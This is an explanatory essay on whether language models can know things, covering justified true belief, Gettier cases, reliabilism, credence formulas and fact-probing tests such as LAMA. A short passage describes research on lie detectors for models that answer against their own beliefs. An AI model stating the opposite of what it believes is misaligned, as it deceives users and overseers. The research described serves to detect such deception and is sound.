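# What it means for a machine to know: definitions of knowledge, the missing truth detector, and language models

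## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine knows

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people acquire it and how far it extends. One of its oldest questions is how knowing something differs from merely happening to be right about it. Since at least 2019, researchers have asked the same question about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce fluent answers on almost any subject, whether or not the answers are true.

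Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot which famous landscape garden is in Okayama, in western Japan, and the chatbot correctly replies that it is Kōrakuen. (This example follows one in the philosopher L.A. Paul's account of machine knowledge.) A guide who works in the garden could have given the same reply, and so could a tourist who picked a name at random from a list, but only the guide would have known. The question is whether the chatbot is more like the guide or the tourist.

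The question is about propositional knowledge, which means knowing that something is the case, for instance that Kōrakuen is in Okayama. Knowing how to prune a pine is different, and a gardener can know how without being able to put it into words. Most philosophers agree that propositional knowledge requires at least a true belief. They disagree about what else it requires, and the traditional answer is justification.

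To believe a statement is to take it to be true. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes belief from imagining by what counts as a mistake. If a French restaurant does not exist, someone who believes they are its head chef is mistaken, but someone who only imagines it is not. A statement is true when things are as it describes them. "Kōrakuen is in Okayama" is true because of where the garden is, and would stay true if everybody forgot it. A belief is justified when the person holding it has good reason for it. The guide, who has walked through the gates every morning, has such a reason, but the tourist only made a lucky guess.

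An atlas can settle whether the chatbot's answer is true. It is harder to determine whether anything inside the system amounts to believing the answer, and whether that belief rests on anything that counts as a reason. The fact that people learn from the chatbot doesn't show that it knows, because an object can carry information without believing it. Hofweber and colleagues give the examples of dictionaries and of tracks in the snow that show which animals have passed. People learn from both, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

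### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights arranged in layers that turn an input into an output. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates the process with the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". The program first cuts the phrase into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each layer then revises every list using the lists for earlier tokens, so the numbers for "plays" can take in information from "Mike" and "Trout" but not from "for". The network uses the list at the last position to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. "Angels", the name of Trout's baseball team, should get a high probability. The program picks a token according to these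 probabilities, adds it to the phrase and repeats the process. This step, called sampling, usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers each time it is asked.

The weights come from training, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) divides into two stages. In pretraining, engineers run the network over a body of text, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Nothing in this procedure checks the text against the world. It treats a sentence that correctly puts Kōrakuen in Okayama the same way as one that puts it in Osaka, and the true sentence has an advantage only to the extent that people write it more often or in more predictable contexts.

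Pretraining yields a system that continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. In the second stage, engineers train it on examples of good replies and then on people's rankings of several replies. The usual aims are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This stage can favor truth, because people can reward true answers. But Hofweber and colleagues concede that the reward may reflect only what the raters believe. A rater who thinks that Kōrakuen is in Osaka will mark the correct answer down.

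The claim that a language model "only predicts tokens" does not establish that it cannot know anything. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores the second stage of training, and it treats a system's training objective as a full description of what the trained system does. Predicting the next word of a travel guide might well require something like a map of Japan, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given model contains one.

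### The probability of a sentence and the strength of a belief

Since these systems run on probabilities, it would be convenient if the probabilities showed how strongly a model believes what it produces. Philosophers use the word credence for a degree of belief expressed as a probability: a person whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.9 is nearly sure of it. A language model also assigns a number between 0 and 1 to any sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it:

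P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The probability a language model gives a sentence, which is the product of its token probabilities, measures how likely the words are to turn up in text. "Kōrakuen is in Okayama" and "Okayama is where one finds Kōrakuen" make the same claim and so should get the same credence, but the two strings have different probabilities. Each extra token can only lower the product, even if it adds nothing to the claim. Credences in a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the probabilities of the two sentences add up to almost 0, because the total probability is spread over all the sentences that might have occurred. The word "was" is extremely probable after "Once upon a time there", but that probability doesn't reflect a belief about anything.

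Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to get from one kind of number to the other. Ask the model whether a statement p is the case, add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent ("yes", "sure" and so on), do the same for the replies that dissent, and take the share of assent:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here cr(p) is the credence, as(p) the total for assent and ds(p) the total for dissent. Suppose a model is asked whether Kōrakuen is in Okayama, and it gives 0.60 to assenting replies, 0.15 to dissenting ones and 0.25 to evasions. Its credence is then 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8. Dividing by the total for assent and dissent leaves out the evasions, so a model trained to be guarded does not look uncertain.

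This at least attaches the number to a claim rather than a string. The formula does not guarantee that the number behaves as a strength of belief should, with high-valued claims harder to dislodge with new evidence, so this has to be tested. The proposal's inventors also point out that it captures only the belief a model reveals in its answers, and would give wrong results for a model able to answer against what it believes.

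### Truth detectors and the things that resemble them

Even a perfect measure of a model's credences would not tell the traveller whether the answer is right. A truth detector would settle that question. It is a sign that is present only when a statement is true, and that a reasoner can recognise without first settling whether the statement is true.

Under the first condition, a truth detector may miss many truths but may never accompany a falsehood. A sign that is right 95 times in 100 is good evidence but not a truth detector, because its user cannot tell from it whether the answer at hand is one of the other five. The second condition is that the sign can be recognised without looking up the facts. This rules out agreement with the facts as a truth detector, even though only true statements have it. Neat handwriting meets the second condition but fails the first, because it is just as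 common in false statements as in true ones. A chatbot with a truth detector could avoid ever stating a falsehood by holding back every answer that lacked the sign. Philosophers dispute whether anything could meet both conditions.

Discussions of language models often confuse truth detectors with belief detectors, which would show what a person or system takes to be true. If a guide sincerely thinks that the garden in Okayama is Kenrokuen, which is in Kanazawa, a belief detector would register the belief and a truth detector would register nothing. A method can also track the truth without tracking belief. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a forecaster of share prices who reverses the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The resulting forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them. Levinstein and Herrmann use the story to warn about probes, small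 classifiers that researchers train to read properties such as truth from a network's internal activity. A probe might sort true statements from false ones very well while its classifications play no part in how the network works.

A lie detector is different because it has to compare what a speaker believes with what the speaker says. The mistaken guide who recommends Kenrokuen says something false but isn't lying. If the same guide wanted to send a rival to the wrong garden, the guide would name Kōrakuen, and that statement would be a lie even though it was true. Reading beliefs alone is not enough, because an honest guide and a deceitful one may share the same belief about the garden and differ only in what they say.

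*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by scoring honesty separately from accuracy. It treats an answer as the model's belief if it stays the same across various related questions. A mismatch between a model's answers and its internal activity is weaker evidence of lying than it may seem. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that when probes of this activity were more accurate than the model's own answers, it was often just because the probes were better calibrated on uncertain cases, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

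Lie detectors are also hard to test, since the tester needs models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney (2026), in *"Did you lie?"*, built 13 such models and checked their hidden beliefs in the reasoning they wrote before answering. Detectors based on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

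A reasoner's feeling of confidence comes closest to what people ordinarily rely on, but it can accompany a falsehood, as when a quiz contestant is certain and wrong. It can also be missing where there is belief. A visitor who steps onto the glass floor of a tower believes that it will hold, or she would stay off it, but she may feel no confidence. Confidence also doesn't track honesty, since a truthful witness may hesitate and a practised liar may be at ease. Language models may have no feelings, but they do produce confident wording, and Levinstein and Herrmann count the tendency to generate falsehoods "with great conviction" among the models' important problems.

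### When a filled blank counted as knowledge

These distinctions matter in practice because people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not already know, and so cannot judge the answer by looking at it. Levinstein and Herrmann mention students who ask such questions, along with companies and governments that use language models to gather and summarise information for decisions. These users treat a report that a model "knows" chemistry or tax law as permission to stop checking, so it matters what the people who tested the model counted as knowing.

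An influential early test required little of a model for it to count as knowing a fact. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) said a model knows a fact if it can fill in the missing word in a sentence expressing that fact, such as "Dante was born in ___". They took facts from sources such as Wikidata, a public database, turned them into sentences with a blank, and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words. The best performer was the larger version of BERT, a Google model that is tiny by today's standards. On some 34,000 facts covering 41 kinds of relation, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time, rising to 74.5% for one-to-one relations, like that of a capital to its country. Overall, it roughly matched a database that conventional software had extracted from text, though the database was given generous help in matching names.

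This is a reasonable measure of what one can get out of a model, but as a definition of knowledge it keeps the requirement of truth and drops belief and justification. An example from Petroni and colleagues shows what is lost. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT's first two guesses were Rome and Florence, both with a log probability of −1.8, or about one chance in six. Naples followed closely, then Milan and Bologna. The right answer is Florence. By that definition, BERT did not know the fact because Rome headed the list, but it would have known it if Florence had scored slightly higher. BERT's probabilities look more like those of someone choosing among Italian cities, which is roughly the position of the tourist with the list of gardens.

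Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might not have done well for the right reasons, since it could have learned which names tend to occur together. They also argued that their scores were a lower bound, because rewording a sentence sometimes brought out a fact that the first wording had not. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) adds that the format can underestimate later models, which learn to continue a text rather than fill a gap in the middle of one.

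The test can also overcount what a model knows. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, altered the sentences by inserting a "not" or by putting a wrong word and a question mark in front, such as "Talk?" before a sentence about what birds can do. Neither change would confuse someone who knows that birds can fly, but BERT's accuracy fell steeply when researchers added negations or irrelevant statements, according to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021). The review also reports that BERT could guess some answers from superficial cues in the wording. Further training on facts made models much more robust, so the weakness was not inherent to the technology. But it shows that filling in one blank correctly is poor evidence of knowledge, and later tests check whether a model answers consistently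 when asked for the same fact in several wordings.

Consistency is not a definition of knowledge, because a model can be consistently wrong. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared how language researchers use the word "know" with the standard definitions in epistemology and found gaps and inconsistencies in the researchers' usage.

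## Knowledge as justified true belief, and why the definition fails

Much of the philosophical work on knowledge since the 1960s has tried to repair or replace the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The idea that knowledge requires something more than true belief goes back to Plato, who also asked why anyone should want more than true belief.

### The road to Larissa and the jury

In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates compares a guide who knows the way to Larissa with one who has never been there but has a true opinion about which road to take. Both will get their party there, so Socrates concludes that true opinion guides action as well as knowledge does. Meno objects that the person with knowledge will always find the way, while the person with true opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates answers that a person with a true opinion will be right for as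 long as they hold it. Meno then wonders why anybody prizes knowledge more than true opinion.

Plato's Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could supposedly move. Such a statue is worth a great deal if it is tied down, but little if it can run away. True opinions are also easy to lose until a person ties them down by "causal reasoning", or working out why they are true, which turns them into lasting knowledge. The guide who has only an opinion about the road may drop it when a stranger points the other way, but the guide who has walked the road will not.

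For a true opinion to become knowledge, reasoning must be what makes it last, since a stubborn person may keep a lucky guess for life. Socrates admits that he is only conjecturing about how this works, though he counts the difference between knowledge and true opinion among the few things he would claim to know. He also repeats that true opinion is no worse for getting an action right. By that standard, a traveller loses nothing if a chatbot names the right garden by luck this time.

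Plato's *Theaetetus*, in Harold North Fowler's 1921 translation, discusses what must be added to true belief to make it knowledge. Theaetetus, a young mathematician, proposes that knowledge is just true opinion. Socrates replies with a counterexample from the law courts, where speakers have only a short time to persuade a jury about a robbery that had no eyewitnesses. If they persuade the jurors of what really happened, the jurors reach the correct verdict from hearsay, but Socrates holds that they judge without knowledge.

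This is a severe standard if it means that only an eyewitness can know about a robbery. Nobody could learn such facts from testimony, and a language model, whose training consists of other people's words, could not know them either. The argument also works on a milder reading, on which the jurors lack knowledge because skilled speakers, who can give a jury whatever opinion they like, could have persuaded them of a falsehood by the same means.

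Theaetetus then remembers hearing that knowledge is true opinion together with an account (*logos*). Socrates considers three meanings of the word. The first is the expression of a thought in speech, but anyone who can talk can supply that for any opinion. The second is a list of a thing's parts in order. Socrates imagines a pupil who correctly begins "Theaetetus" with TH, a single letter in Greek, but begins "Theodorus" with a T. He can list every letter of "Theaetetus" in order and still does not know its first syllable.

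Finally, an account might be a mark that distinguishes a thing from everything else, such as the sun's being the brightest body in the heavens. But a person who has an opinion about Theaetetus in particular must already have in mind what sets him apart, including the particular shape of his snub nose. A second opinion about the difference would add nothing. If the account has to be *knowledge* of the difference, the definition is circular, because it explains knowledge as true opinion plus knowledge. Plato ends the dialogue with every proposal rejected.

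### Gettier's two cases

Modern philosophers put justification in the place of the account. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, stated the result in order to refute it. A person S knows a statement P if and only if:

1. S believes P,
2. P is true, and
3. S's belief in P is justified.

The phrase "if and only if" means that all three conditions must hold for someone to know P, and that anyone for whom they hold does know P. Gettier disputed only the second claim. He used the same argument against Roderick Chisholm's definition, which required adequate evidence instead of justification, and A.J. Ayer's, which required the right to be sure. He adds in a footnote that Plato seems to consider a definition of this sort in the *Theaetetus* and perhaps accepts one in the *Meno*.

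The definition requires outright belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* distinguishes from the weaker state of being fairly confident that something is probably true. BERT's guesses about the composer's birthplace would not meet this condition, whether or not they were justified.

Gettier relied on two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as when all the evidence is misleading. The second is that if someone is justified in believing P, correctly deduces Q from it and accepts Q for that reason, they are justified in believing Q.

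Gettier's first case concerns two men, Smith and Jones, who have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore believes that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But the president was wrong, and Smith will get the job. Smith also has ten coins in his own pocket, though he has never counted them. His conclusion is true, and he is justified in believing it because he deduced it from something he had strong evidence for. Yet he does not know it, because it is true only because of the coins in his own pocket, and he inferred it from the coins in Jones's.

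In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, since Jones has always driven one and has just offered Smith a lift in one. A statement of the form "A or B" is true if either part is true, so Smith can deduce "Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona", picking Barcelona at random because he has no idea where his friend Brown is. In fact, the Ford is a rental, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith again has a justified true belief that isn't knowledge.

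Such cases are now called Gettier cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists agree that they refuted the traditional definition. Matthias Steup, cited in Hauptli's *Supplement to Lectures on Gettier's "Is JTB Knowledge?"* (2013), distinguishes two kinds of luck. A lucky guess is a belief that was unlikely to be true given the person's evidence, like the tourist's random choice from a list of gardens. A lucky truth is a belief that was unlikely to be true given the facts of the situation, however good the evidence looked. Requiring justification rules out lucky guesses but not lucky truths such as Smith's belief.

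The same problem arises without Gettier's rather artificial deductions. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell described someone who looks at a stopped clock, thinks it is running, and happens to look when it shows the right time. That person has a true belief about the time but does not know it. Griffin recounts a similar case that Russell published in 1912, in which a man correctly believes that the late prime minister's name begins with B, but only because he thinks of Balfour, when the right man is Campbell-Bannerman. Russell concluded from such examples that only some true beliefs are knowledge. Gettier used the same kind of example against the proposal that justification distinguishes those beliefs from the rest. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described an observer who mistakes a swarm of insects for smoke and concludes that a fire is burning below. There is a fire,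 but it was lit so recently that it has not begun to smoke, and the insects have come for the roasting meat.

### A language model and the head of Nvidia

A change of leadership at the chipmaker Nvidia produced a real case in November 2026. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and long-standing chief executive, resigned on November 12. The board put its finance chief, Colette Kress, in charge and announced a search for a permanent successor, according to Business Standard's *After 11 days as interim CEO*. It also ruled out Huang's return, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that it reversed that decision within days. Huang was chief executive again on November 23, with President Trump's endorsement, as Horsley, Bond and Kurtzleben (2026) reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*.

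Suppose a language model's training text ends in October 2026 and the model cannot search the web. In December a user asks who runs Nvidia, and it answers "Jensen Huang". The answer is true. Suppose also that the model believes it, and that text can give a model reasons. Its reasons are then about as good as text can provide, since many news reports and company statements named Huang as chief executive and were correct when written.

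The same model would have given the same answer on November 18, on the same evidence, and it would have been wrong. If the board had gone ahead with its search, the answer would probably have been wrong in December too. The model was right in December because the board changed its mind, but its evidence included nothing about that. As with the stopped clock, the answer stayed the same while the correct answer changed and then changed back. A sailor who lost contact with the news in October and came ashore in December would be in the same position, but a model without access to current information is in it whenever a user asks about something that may have changed.

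Luck arguably plays a smaller part here than in Gettier's stories. The reports in the training text show how central Huang was to the company, which is presumably part of why the board wanted him back, whereas Brown's whereabouts have nothing to do with Jones's car. The example would be cleaner if the board had hired a stranger who also happened to be called Jensen Huang. The model would then have given the right name while its evidence concerned somebody else, as in Russell's example of the prime minister. Even in the original version, though, the model had no evidence of the eleven days during which its answer was false, and a model whose text included the reinstatement would plainly have been in a better position.

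### The ban on false premises

In both of Gettier's cases, Smith infers his belief from a falsehood. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket because he believes that Jones will get the job, and that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona because he believes that Jones owns a Ford. An obvious repair, which handles both cases, is to add a fourth condition that the person must not have inferred the belief from anything false.

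How the repair applies to the stopped clock and the Nvidia answer is less clear. If the model's reasoning includes the premise "Huang has stayed in office since October", that premise is false, and the repair correctly denies that the model knows the answer. But someone could also write the reasoning as "Huang was chief executive in October, and chief executives rarely change within two months". Both premises are then true, so the belief counts as knowledge. The verdict depends on how someone chooses to write out the reasoning, which is a bad sign in a definition, and a worse one when no one is sure that the system reasoned in steps at all.

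A barn case that Alvin Goldman made famous involves no inference. A driver passes through a district where the inhabitants have put up barn facades to look prosperous, and nobody can tell them from real barns at that distance. The version in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (Zagzebski, 1994) has three facades for every real barn. The driver looks at one of the real barns and thinks, "That's a fine barn." The belief is true, and normal eyesight in good light justifies it. Most philosophers who discuss the case deny that the driver knows, because a glance at almost any neighbouring structure would have produced a false belief.

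The driver has not inferred anything from a false premise. John Pollock, whose version Hauptli quotes, observes that the possibility of facades has probably never crossed the driver's mind. Defenders of the ban could count everything a person takes for granted as a premise, including "things around here that look like barns are barns". But people take many false things for granted without losing what they know. The guide at Kōrakuen may assume that every map of Japan marks the garden correctly, and one misprinted map would not stop the guide from knowing where the garden is. The ban would have to cover only the false assumptions that matter, and nobody can say which those are without already having an idea of what knowledge requires.

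Some philosophers think the driver does know, since the barn is real and the driver sees it clearly. Pollock offers them a simpler example. Someone sees a red ball and correctly judges that it is red, without noticing the red lamps shining on it, which would make a white ball look the same. As in the barn case, the problem is in the surroundings, not the reasoning. Philosophers kept inventing such examples, and Hauptli notes that Robert Shope had catalogued 98 by 1983.

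### Zagzebski's argument

Linda Zagzebski argued that this supply of counterexamples would never run out. Her argument covers any definition on which knowledge is true belief plus some further ingredient, whether its defenders call the ingredient justification, warrant or reliability. It goes as follows:

1. The further ingredient has a close connection with truth but does not guarantee it. So there can be a false belief that has enough of the ingredient for knowledge.
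2. The falsity of such a belief is a matter of bad luck. If it came from some feature that one could describe in general terms, a philosopher could write the absence of that feature into the definition, and the ingredient would then guarantee truth after all.
3. One can change the story by adding a piece of good luck that makes the belief true and has no connection with the ingredient. The person therefore has exactly as much of the ingredient as before.
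4. The belief is now true and has everything else that the definition demands, but it is true only because one accident cancelled another. It is not knowledge.

In Zagzebski's example, a woman called Mary looks into her dimly lit living room, sees a man in her husband's usual chair fifteen feet away, and takes him for her husband. She has made this judgment many times and has almost always been right. This time the man is her husband's brother, who looks much like him and who she has strong reason to think is in Australia. Her eyes are working as usual and nobody is trying to fool her, but her belief that her husband is in the living room is false. Zagzebski then adds that the husband is sitting on the other side of the room, out of Mary's sight. This makes her belief true without changing her eyesight, her care or her reasons.

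Zagzebski built this case against Alvin Plantinga, who held that a belief has warrant when it comes from faculties that are working properly, in surroundings that suit them, according to a design aimed at truth. Plantinga had suggested that Gettier cases arise from a small mismatch between faculties and surroundings. Zagzebski replied that if Mary's small error deprives her of warrant, then many ordinary beliefs lack it too, and people know much less than Plantinga supposed. If it doesn't, his definition counts a belief that is true only by luck as knowledge.

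A more elaborate repair requires that the justification be undefeated, meaning that no further truth would undermine it if the person learned it. This handles Smith's case, because he would give up his belief about the coins if he learned that Jones had not got the job. But the condition has to be either very strong or too weak. If a belief is false, some truth would always undermine it, if only the truth that it is false. A condition that rules out every such truth therefore guarantees that the belief is true.

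Zagzebski's example against weaker versions is a doctor whose patient has all the symptoms of a virus, X, and very high levels of antibodies to it. No other known virus fits, and everything in the doctor's evidence is true. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an old infection because of a quirk in the patient's body. The doctor's diagnosis of virus X is therefore false, even though it is justified and, by any reasonable standard, undefeated. Zagzebski then changes the case so that the patient has also caught virus X, but too recently for it to have affected the symptoms or the blood test. The diagnosis is now true, but the doctor still does not know that the patient has virus X.

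The step most open to challenge is the claim that a false belief can always be made true without changing the extra ingredient. The claim holds if the ingredient depends on the person's evidence, faculties or general success rate, but not if it is itself a connection to the fact. In 1967 Goldman proposed that a person knows something only if the fact has caused the belief in an appropriate way. A false belief has no corresponding fact to cause it, so it could not have this ingredient, and the construction could not start. Zagzebski's argument allows for this, since it leaves a choice between accepting Gettier cases and requiring an ingredient that guarantees truth.

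### What a guarantee of truth demands

Michael Williams, whom Hauptli also cites, points out that philosophers long took geometry as their model of knowledge. They considered a belief justified if somebody had deduced it from self-evident starting points, which guaranteed that it was true. Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing a falsehood. That assumption became natural only when philosophers extended the word "knowledge" to beliefs that the evidence supports without proving, so on this account the problem is much newer than the definition.

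Suppose the president tells Smith on two different mornings that Jones will get the job, and the president is right on one morning and wrong on the other. Smith has the same reasons for trusting him both times. If justification guarantees truth, those reasons do not justify Smith's belief on the morning when the president is wrong, so they do not justify it on the other morning either. To be justified, Smith would need something more that is never present when the statement is false.

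Many philosophers also want people to be able to find their justification by examining their own reasons, because justification is supposed to guide them before they know the outcome. Smith would then have to recognise the extra sign without first finding out who got the job, which would make the sign a truth detector. The Nvidia model would need one too, to determine from its October text alone that its December answer was still correct.

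A definition can avoid this demand by dropping the assumption that people can recognise their own justification. Goldman's causal connection guarantees that a belief is true, but Smith could not tell by reflection whether his belief had that connection. This might be a good account of what knowledge is, but it would not help a traveller decide whether to trust an answer, because checking for the connection involves checking the fact.

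Zagzebski found few philosophers who accepted outright that justification guarantees truth. One was Robert Almeder, who argued in 1974 that establishing that a belief is justified also involves establishing that it is true. Justification in that sense would not work as a truth detector, since nobody could establish it without also establishing the truth. Zagzebski found the argument implausible for other reasons. People can often find out whether a statement is true without asking whether a particular believer is justified. And even if establishing that a belief is justified did involve establishing that it is true, it would not follow that a justified belief must be true.

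Robert Fogelin tried to explain why both answers about Smith's justification seem correct. In his view, "justified" covers both whether a person formed the belief responsibly and whether the grounds establish its truth. Smith formed his belief responsibly, but his grounds did not establish its truth. They look strong only to someone with his limited information, and readers of the story have more. This explains well why Smith seems justified but does not seem to know. But it judges the grounds using facts that Smith lacks, and Smith, like the user of a chatbot, has to judge without them.

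### Living with luck, or dropping justification

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, epistemologists have long agreed with Plato that knowledge excludes luck. Zagzebski says a philosopher could reject this and accept Gettier cases as knowledge if they thought that even the best-justified theories are usually false, as most scientific hypotheses and the systems of Plato, Spinoza, Kant and Hegel may have been. Anyone who found the truth would then be lucky anyway. Zagzebski expects most philosophers to find this view unattractive and suggests that they add a condition about luck to the definition of knowledge. Reliability, sensitivity and safety are attempts to say what such a condition would exclude.

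In *Why Knowledge Is Merely True Belief* (1992), Crispin Sartwell went further and rejected the need for justification. He argued that a person who asks whether something is so wants to believe the truth about it, and that knowledge is success in that aim. Justification is valuable because it is the best means of reaching the truth and the best test of whether one has reached it, but a means to a goal is not part of the goal. If people also wanted justification for its own sake, inquiry would have two separate goals, and Sartwell doubted that one concept of knowledge could cover both.

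On this view Smith knows about the coins, the jurors know who committed the robbery, and the Nvidia model knows who runs the company if it believes anything at all. The tourist who picked a garden at random still does not know, because guessing is not believing. Sartwell's view also counts people as knowing when they firmly believe something for a terrible reason, such as a dream, and turn out to be right. Most philosophers take this as a reason to reject the view. It does fit the road to Larissa, where the party needed only true opinion. But the party first had to choose a guide, and for that they needed to ask about reasons. Sartwell can agree, since he keeps justification as a test. His definition only moves the difficult question from the theory of knowledge to the theory of whom to believe.

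Other critics doubt the method. Gettier gave almost no argument that Smith lacks knowledge and expected readers to see it. Hauptli compares this with how Socrates gets people to withdraw their definitions, and describes both as a search for balance between a theory and the judgments people make before they have one. If those judgments varied between groups, they would be a poor test of a definition. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that American students of East Asian and South Asian descent were more willing than those of European descent to say that the person in a Gettier case knows. Later, larger studies mostly did not find this difference. Their results make it more likely that the judgment about Smith is widespread, though a widespread judgment may still only show how people use the word "knowledge".

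Peter Geach objected to the demand for a definition. People know many things without being able to define the terms they use to express them, and he called the contrary assumption the Socratic fallacy. If he was right, the failure of the three conditions does not cast doubt on the difference between the guide and the tourist, which examples can make clear enough.

Susan Haack suspected that no definition would ever satisfy everyone, because knowledge is all or nothing while justification comes in degrees. However much justification a definition requires, some lucky beliefs will qualify unless the requirement is so strict that hardly anything counts as knowledge. She thought it more important to ask what makes evidence for a belief better or worse. We can answer that question in the Nvidia case even if philosophers never agree on whether the model knew. Text from October is good evidence about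 who ran the company in October, but it becomes weaker evidence about the present each month.

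## Definitions by reliability, tracking and virtue, and knowledge without definition

The dispute over Gettier's cases led many epistemologists to focus less on the reasons a person can give and more on how a belief is connected to the fact it is about. Some ask how often the process that produced the belief produces true ones. Others ask what the person would have believed if the facts had been different, or whether the person's own ability explains why the belief is true. Timothy Williamson thinks the search for a definition was a mistake, and instead uses knowledge to explain belief and evidence.

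### Beliefs from reliable processes

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) compared good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly yield true beliefs, while guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation often yield false ones. He proposed that a belief is justified if the process that causes it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, called reliabilism, a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards justifies a belief better than a distant glimpse does, because beliefs formed from distant glimpses are more often wrong.

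The process need not be perfectly reliable, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman gave no exact threshold because he thought the ordinary idea of justification has none. For processes that work on earlier beliefs, such as reasoning, he required reliability only when those beliefs are true, since even good reasoning can lead to false conclusions if the premises are false. The earlier beliefs must also be justified.

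The definition relies on notions such as truth, cause and frequency, and avoids notions such as evidence and good reason, which are as hard to explain as justification itself. It also makes justification depend only on how a belief was formed and preserved. A woman who learned at school that Lincoln was born in 1809 may have forgotten how she learned it. She has no reasons to give, yet she seems justified, and reliabilism can explain this because a reliable memory has preserved a belief that she was justified in forming. A language model is in a similar position with most of what it learned in pretraining, which adjusted its weights but left it no documents to cite.

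A reliable process can still produce a belief that is true only by luck, and Goldman left Gettier cases to a further condition on knowledge. The process behind the model's answer about Nvidia may well have been reliable, so reliabilism alone does not explain why that answer seems to fall short of knowledge.

### The clairvoyant and the human thermometer

The most discussed counterexamples to reliabilism involve people who are reliable but have no idea that they are. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) recounts one that Laurence BonJour published in 1980. Norman's clairvoyant hunches are always right, but he has never checked them and has no evidence for or against having such a power. One day he gets a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. According to the simplest form of reliabilism, his belief is justified.

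BonJour argued that Norman is irrational whether or not he believes he is clairvoyant. If he does, he has no reason to believe it. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he could not have found out where the president is, and he should drop his belief about the president's location.

In an example from Keith Lehrer, a surgeon operating on the brain of a man called Truetemp secretly implants a very accurate thermometer and a small computer that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp later finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he believes it without checking. The process is reliable, but he has no idea where the thought came from. Lehrer denied that such a belief is justified.

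Goldman later suggested judging a process by how reliable it would be in worlds that fit people's general beliefs about reality. Clairvoyance would be unreliable there, so Norman's belief would not be justified. But Beddor points out that people have no general beliefs about implanted thermometers, so the suggestion does not help with Truetemp.

Jack Lyons blames the origin of the process. He holds that a belief not inferred from other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through some mixture of inborn structure and learning. A system produced by surgery does not meet this condition. Lyons supports the condition with the case of Nyrmoon, an alien whose species evolved clairvoyance and who seems justified in trusting a hunch. Beddor replies by imagining a cousin of Nyrmoon's who was born without the power and gained it an hour later from radioactive waste. Her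 hunches are even more reliable than Nyrmoon's, and Beddor thinks her beliefs are just as justified. It is also unclear whether training a language model would count as the right kind of learning.

A more convincing reply is that Norman has evidence against his hunch. If he were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed by now, and he has presumably never met anyone with such a power. Truetemp, too, should know that people cannot sense the temperature to a tenth of a degree. Beddor tests this reply by imagining Norman as a baby who sees his mother, hears the dog barking and senses by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has not had the chance to gather evidence against his power, and Beddor is inclined to think that his belief is justified. If so, the adult is unjustified because he ignores evidence, and not merely because he doesn't know that he is reliable. A language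 model whose training text includes many reports of chatbots inventing facts is arguably more like the adult than the baby.

This reply needs an account of evidence against a belief, and reliabilists want one that does not take the notion of evidence for granted. Goldman tried to give one in 1979. In his example, Jones's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at the age of seven and that his memories of that year are not genuine. Jones has excellent reason to trust them but keeps believing his memories, which are accurate. Goldman denied that Jones is justified, because Jones could have thought through what his parents had said, and that reliable process would have made him give up the belief. He therefore added the condition that a belief is justified only if no reliable process available to the believer would have led them to give it up.

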